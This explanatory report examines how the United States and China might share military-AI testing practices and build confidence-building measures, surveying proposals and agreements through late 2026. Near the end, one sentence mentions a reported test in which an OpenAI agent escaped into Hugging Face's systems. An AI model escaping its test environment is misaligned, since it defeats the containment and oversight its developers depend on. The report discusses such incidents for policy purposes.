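RAND concluded that the United States should probably avoid technical cooperation with China and start with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. It also suggested discussing "red lines", the points at which a system's dangerous abilities call for greater concern. The United States might learn from talks about incident reporting, since all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it and American officials were still debating how to design it. RAND thought early contact was useful even without a joint project, because specialists who already know each other can cooperate later if needed. It conceded that some non-technical subjects could have the seatbelt effect too.

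Bucknall and colleagues were more willing to consider technical work, and asked which kinds carry the least risk. They examined four dangers. Joint research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own country. It might expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It might also let a hostile partner do damage, for example by planting a back door in shared software.

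Bucknall and colleagues judged it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Confirming such a claim seldom makes the system more capable. But inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, and a partner that helped design the checks could leave a flaw that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggested developing the checks in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident. They mostly standardise existing knowledge, so agreeing on them reveals few secrets.

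Evaluations are riskier to share because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, to see how dangerous it could be. For example, language models do much better at many tasks when told to "think step by step". Testers use this technique, and developers have built the same instruction into some of their products. A state that shares such techniques may be showing its rival how to use a model's hidden abilities. Tests for false or biased content carry much less of this risk.

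The reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues supports the line that Horowitz and Scharre drew, although it was not about military testing. Common standards and openness about testing processes resemble protocols, while the actual test methods belong with evaluations. But the more both sides already know about what goes into protocols, the less risky those protocols are and the less the rival learns about making its systems safer. The benefit would have to come from something else, such as a stronger habit of testing or less fear of the other side. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits.

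*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, is more optimistic than the 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues, which it cites. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Americans and Chinese. It calls research on managing AI's risks "often an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and says that sharing much of what researchers learn would have "little to no competitive cost". Sören Mindermann and Yoshua Bengio worked on both documents, so the second does not independently confirm the first. One of the Singapore priorities is to develop harder tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, a subject that RAND and Bucknall and colleagues had singled out as sensitive.

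Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes a more modest approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). A column in the Jewish World Review quotes his warning that without some view of each other's efforts, leaders on both sides will "assume the worst" and believe the other is giving up safety for speed. The columnist thought trust was unrealistic but mutual visibility was possible. This is probably the best argument for openness about testing, because it doesn't require either side to teach the other anything, but neither can easily verify what the other chooses to show.

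According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. This is close to what RAND had advised. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes starting the dialogue with information about risks and methods of assessing and reducing them. If those methods are discussed in detail, the dialogue could soon lead into the technical matters that RAND wanted to avoid.

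One American argument for the talks may also make them harder. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that former American officials had argued that safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, and the same exposure made the recipients of nuclear help wary.

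## Which measures have been proposed since, and what have governments adopted?

Since "Killer Apps" was published, researchers have proposed many ways to lower the risks of military AI without requiring states to share their testing methods. Governments have adopted only a few, mostly as statements of principle. The United States and China now hold official talks on AI, but neither has announced sharing a method for testing military systems with the other.

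### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Most of the proposals are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of unintended war without banning a weapon. Examples include notification, transparency and hotlines. The idea took shape in the Cold War. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders accepted that they might one day fight, but neither side wanted a war to start by accident or misunderstanding. The two countries agreed on a hotline in 1963 and began negotiating rules for encounters between their navies in 1967.

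American and Soviet warships often met at close quarters, and either side could have mistaken a collision for an attack. To reduce this risk, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the navies ways to tell each other about submarines and ship movements, and provided for regular consultation. Neither navy had to give up any ships or show the other how it trained its captains. In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre used this agreement as the model for their most detailed AI proposal.

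Such measures depend on rivals wanting to avoid the same accident, and they have had mixed results elsewhere. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes on their Himalayan border in 2020, but both sides generally kept to the rule against using firearms, which probably saved lives. In cyberspace, states could not agree on basic definitions, and some did not want limits on their own behaviour.

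### Signals, talks and codes of conduct

The simplest measure is for leaders to say publicly that military AI needs rigorous testing. Officials who want a test to go ahead can then point to the statement, and other governments may worry less that a rival is rushing. Horowitz and Scharre thought such statements would be more credible if the government also invested heavily in testing, and unconvincing if its conduct contradicted them. The United States has that problem today. The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in 2020, including reliability, but since January 2026 one of its boards has been able to waive tests, so a Chinese analyst would have good reason to pay more attention to the board than to the principles.

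Track II dialogues, in which experts from rival states talk without representing their governments, commit nobody to anything, so they carry little risk but cannot settle much. They are useful because the experts come to understand and trust each other, and some later join their governments. In September 2026, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* described one US-China group whose ideas help inform official discussions. The group urged both governments to prepare in case AI disrupts the networks that control nuclear weapons or carries out a military cyberattack. Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

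Talks between the armed forces can deal with particular systems. For example, before a navy sends an autonomous vessel into disputed waters, its officers could explain how the vessel will behave and answer questions. Because the talks are private, neither side has to look tough for the public. Horowitz and Scharre conceded that these talks are hardest to hold when trust is low and both sides need them most.

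States could also write a code of conduct for military AI, with or without legal force. A vague code might take the place of a more useful agreement, while states arguing over a detailed one could set up competing negotiations, as happened with cyber operations. A government that held back a weapon because it trusted the code would be exposed if its rival cheated. Horowitz and Scharre thought this was a particular concern for democracies, which are often more likely to comply with agreements they sign. They expected these incentives to favour an informal code that does not restrict anyone's forces.

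### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Suppose an uncrewed vessel fires on a foreign patrol boat. The patrol boat's government cannot tell whether a commander ordered the attack, the software malfunctioned, or the software followed its instructions in a situation nobody had foreseen. A human captain can understand an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but the vessel will follow its program even where a sensible officer would not. If it has lost contact with its base, nobody can call it back.

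Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous systems behave around other countries' forces, especially in the air and at sea. States might also tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries could consult about incidents, perhaps over a hotline while one was still happening. The agreement would not need legal force, but it would probably have to be in writing so that everyone knew what to expect.

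The proposal's main attraction is that other states could check compliance. Two drones that look identical may run quite different software, which is a serious obstacle to arms control, but anyone nearby can see what a drone does. If uncrewed vessels had to stay 500 metres away from crewed warships, for example, a warship could measure the distance by radar without knowing anything about the vessel's code. Such a rule might also improve testing, because a navy whose vessels kept breaking it would have to find out why, and could do so without its rival's help.

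Watching a vessel behave well for years does not show what it will do when someone shoots at it, and a software update can change its behaviour overnight. The agreement would therefore give better assurance about ordinary encounters than about the rare ones in which a mistake is most dangerous.

Horowitz and Scharre also drew on prize law, which European states developed mainly between the 15th and 19th centuries to govern how ships treated each other in wartime. Warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy vessels) operated on their own at sea, so the law set out which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they had to treat captured crews. It broke down in the First World War because a submarine had to surface to comply, which exposed it to attack. Ideally, then, breaking a rule should hurt the state that breaks it, as when an army that refuses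 to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

One rule they considered is that autonomous systems should fire only after someone has fired on them. If every country followed it, no machine would start the shooting. A country could also announce on its own that it will follow the rule, and advise others to do the same. But the machine would have to recognise an attack correctly, and such recognition can fail, as when a computer mistook a plastic turtle for a rifle.

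States could also use paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous their systems are. These markings would be hard to get right because a system may have several modes. Accidents have happened because operators misunderstood what their own equipment was doing, and outside observers know far less than those operators did. Marking is also optional, so a state could use it to deceive. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

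Another option is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones or the flight paths of airliners. The areas where an accident is most likely to escalate are often claimed by two countries, and a government may fear that withdrawing its drones would weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre thought such limits would work best where the countries at least agree that a dispute exists and already have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

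The history of US-China relations gives reason to doubt that these rules would work. The two countries signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that incidents have continued, but still saw the agreements as something to build on. However, rules against accidents do little to stop a pilot who flies too close on purpose. A state could also program a drone to harass its rival and then blame the software.

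In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) again called for an autonomous incidents agreement, which could build on the existing US-China dialogue about incidents at sea.

### Human control of nuclear launch

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed measures for nuclear weapons, including an agreement that humans will make every decision to launch. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that reportedly worked partly in this way.

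A government with a dead hand is sure of retaliating even if it is destroyed, so it has less reason to launch on an unclear warning. Giving up the system could therefore increase the pressure to strike early. Horowitz and Scharre thought cheating on an agreement to keep humans in charge would do little harm, because most states would sign only if they already meant to do so. By the same reasoning, the agreement would do little to change those states' behavior. Horowitz and Scharre also proposed a ban on uncrewed submarines, fighters and bombers that carry nuclear weapons, which no nuclear state was known to have deployed.

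In his 2026 article, Horowitz argued that a state's willingness to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces depends mainly on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state confident that it could retaliate has little reason to hand urgent decisions to a machine, but one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may accept a less reliable system because it is faster. If Horowitz is right, promises of human control are least reliable from the states where they matter most, and reassuring those states that their weapons would survive may reduce the danger more than a statement about AI would.

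Horowitz expects a period of hype in which people trust AI more than its performance justifies, and perhaps a later one in which they trust it too little. Overconfidence would be especially dangerous in early warning. In 1983 a Soviet system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a malfunction. A future officer who trusts the machine more might believe a false report. Developers would also have to train a warning system largely on simulated attacks, because there have been so few real ones. Horowitz thinks the United States and China may share an interest in dialogue and agreements on human involvement in early warning.

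### Other proposals

Before Horowitz and Scharre, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania had set out options for great powers to work together on AI safety and security, in a 2019 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, made a proposal closer to the example of the nuclear locks. It urged research on safeguards against unauthorised use, which the United States could share with Russia and China if appropriate.

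In a February 2020 article, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, called for US-China confidence-building measures covering military AI. He too cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. Horowitz and Scharre took the article as a sign that parts of the Chinese military might cooperate, especially if they were willing to match American openness.

In 2023, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Its proposals included crisis hotlines, incident reports, joint red-teaming and shared evaluations. Companies could carry out many of these themselves, which matters because companies, rather than armed forces, build the models. But shared evaluations again raise the problem that a good test can also help a rival improve its system.

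Scharre has more recently taken up the idea of "circuit breakers" for military AI, modelled on the pauses in trading used in financial markets. Each military would have to build such pauses into its own systems and would need some assurance that an enemy would not attack during one. A working hotline might help provide that assurance, though probably more in a crisis than once a war had begun.

### What governments have agreed

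Governments have adopted mostly principles. The summits in the table are part of a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Date | Step | Participants | Result | Known sharing of testing practice with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM summit, The Hague | About 60 governments, including the United States and China | General call for responsible use | None |
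| February 2023, revised in November | US Political Declaration on military AI | 60 countries by 2026, without China or Russia | Principles, including rigorous testing | None |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | United States and China | Exchange of views on AI risks | None |
| September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | About 60 governments, including the United States but not China | "Blueprint for Action" | None |
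| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement | United States and China | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | None |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | Large majority in favour; Russia and North Korea against | International law applies to military AI; states to submit their views | None |
| February 2026 | REAIM summit, A Coruña | 35 of 85 countries, without the United States or China | Further principles | None |
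| September 2026 | Trump-Xi summit, Washington | United States and China | AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | None |
| November 2026 | Trump-Xi meeting, Shenzhen | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the United States | Expected beforehand, none reported |

The Political Declaration deals most directly with testing. It asks states to test military AI throughout its life and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each state remains responsible for its own tests and need not share the results. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage from the revised text. Support for the REAIM summits from the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, has weakened. China did not back the text in Seoul, and neither country backed the one in A Coruña.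 The organisers did not invite Russia to the summit in The Hague, and Russia voted against the UN resolution.

The Geneva talks grew out of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The Chinese delegation also appears to have been poorly suited to comparing testing methods, even if both governments had wanted to do so.

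In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is close to what Horowitz and Scharre had proposed three years earlier. The agreement covers the decision to launch, but leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice a leader relies on when making it. It also has no means of verification.

Talks devoted to AI did not resume until September 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. This may help the dialogue survive, since both governments care a great deal about trade. But trade and finance officials are poorly suited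 to explain how a drone will behave in the South China Sea, and the arrangement differs considerably from the military talks that Horowitz and Scharre had in mind.

Donald Trump and Xi announced a dialogue and incident channel later that month, but their governments described it in different terms. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. This difference is harmless. The more important gaps are that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A commentary from Tsinghua University mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into the systems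 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such a case. The commentary also criticises China for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are best understood as confidence-building measures. They do not slow either country's AI development, and they include no verification or enforcement. This description is fair, and it is a reasonable standard for judging them. The 1963 hotline did not limit weapons either, but a hotline is useful only if both sides know when to use it.

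The November meeting could have brought the first real exchange on testing. On 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). No government had come closer to the openness about testing that Horowitz and Scharre discussed in 2021. However, Bessent was talking about advanced models in general and did not mention weapons tests. "Best practices" could mean anything from an outline of procedures to the test methods themselves, which are much riskier to share.

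After the meeting, Bessent instead told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These commitments are very different, because a missile defence system that fires by itself at an incoming rocket would break the first but probably not the second.

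Xi spoke in more general terms, saying that the two countries should prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report on the meeting. By 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Human involvement is also a low standard, since people reviewed the targets on the first day of the war with Iran and the school in Minab was still hit.
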